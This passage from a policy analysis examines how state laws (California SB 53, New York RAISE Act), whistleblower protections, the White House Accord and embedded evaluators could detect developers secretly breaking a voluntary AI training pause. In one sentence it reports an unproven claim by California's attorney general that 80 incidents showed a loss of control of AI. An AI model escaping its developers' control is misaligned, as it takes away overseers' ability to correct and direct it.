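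California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal models more directly. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using its models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it gives the state, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the state may learn something about a hidden model that rivals do not.

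The duty has gaps. The summary describes risk, so it need not state how capable a model is or how much compute was used to train it. The public report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to somebody else. Lawfare notes that the stricter duties in California and New York apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold anything could therefore train a very large model without being subject to them.

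New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's text closely. Developers usually have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Neither state requires an independent audit. Both require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but a developer can choose the evaluators and the terms and still describe the arrangement truthfully. Illinois also has a transparency bill, SB 315, which Anthropic backed, according to The Decoder.

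California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation. If a breach were worth $1 billion to a developer, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of detection were at least 99.9 per cent. The state can do more damage by suing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the attorney general claimed the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The claim is unproven. A suit can force a company to hand over internal documents, though usually long after a six-month pause would have ended.

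### Who may speak up

An employee who knows about a secret training run may be the quickest source of evidence, and the law protects some employees who report what they know. SB 53 covers staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

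Breaking a voluntary pause is not in itself illegal, so whistleblower law might not protect an engineer who reported a training run that broke it. If she told a rival or the press, she could lose her job and be sued for revealing trade secrets. Protections limited to staff who assess risks might also exclude her if her work was training models, although California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities.

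The parties to a pause could narrow this gap by writing the pause into the frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. A secret breach would then violate state law, and an employee could report it to the attorney general as such. This is an inference from the law's text, and no court has tested it. A developer could still change its framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Rivals would therefore learn of an open withdrawal well within the four months in the earlier example of a tempted developer.

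### What the White House Accord adds

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The Accord adds external auditors, which Californian law leaves out. OpenAI says its November assessments support that commitment, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of what Altman promised.

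By that comparison, the Accord seems to demand little. An auditor could confirm that a company's safeguards work as described without asking how many models the company has. As Tom's Guide points out, the companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. The Accord may help a pause mainly because Google, Meta and xAI have now accepted outside audits in principle, so negotiators of a later agreement could ask for wider access instead of starting from none.

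By November, Amodei wanted more than voluntary steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads these proposals as a minimum.

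Even with better terms, the arrangements for embedded evaluators at both companies would still be voluntary. Apollo's ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, and a developer about to break a pause could decline to renew them. A law requiring embedded evaluators would prevent that. Until there is one, the parties to a pause could at least agree that any evaluator who loses access must tell the other parties the same day.
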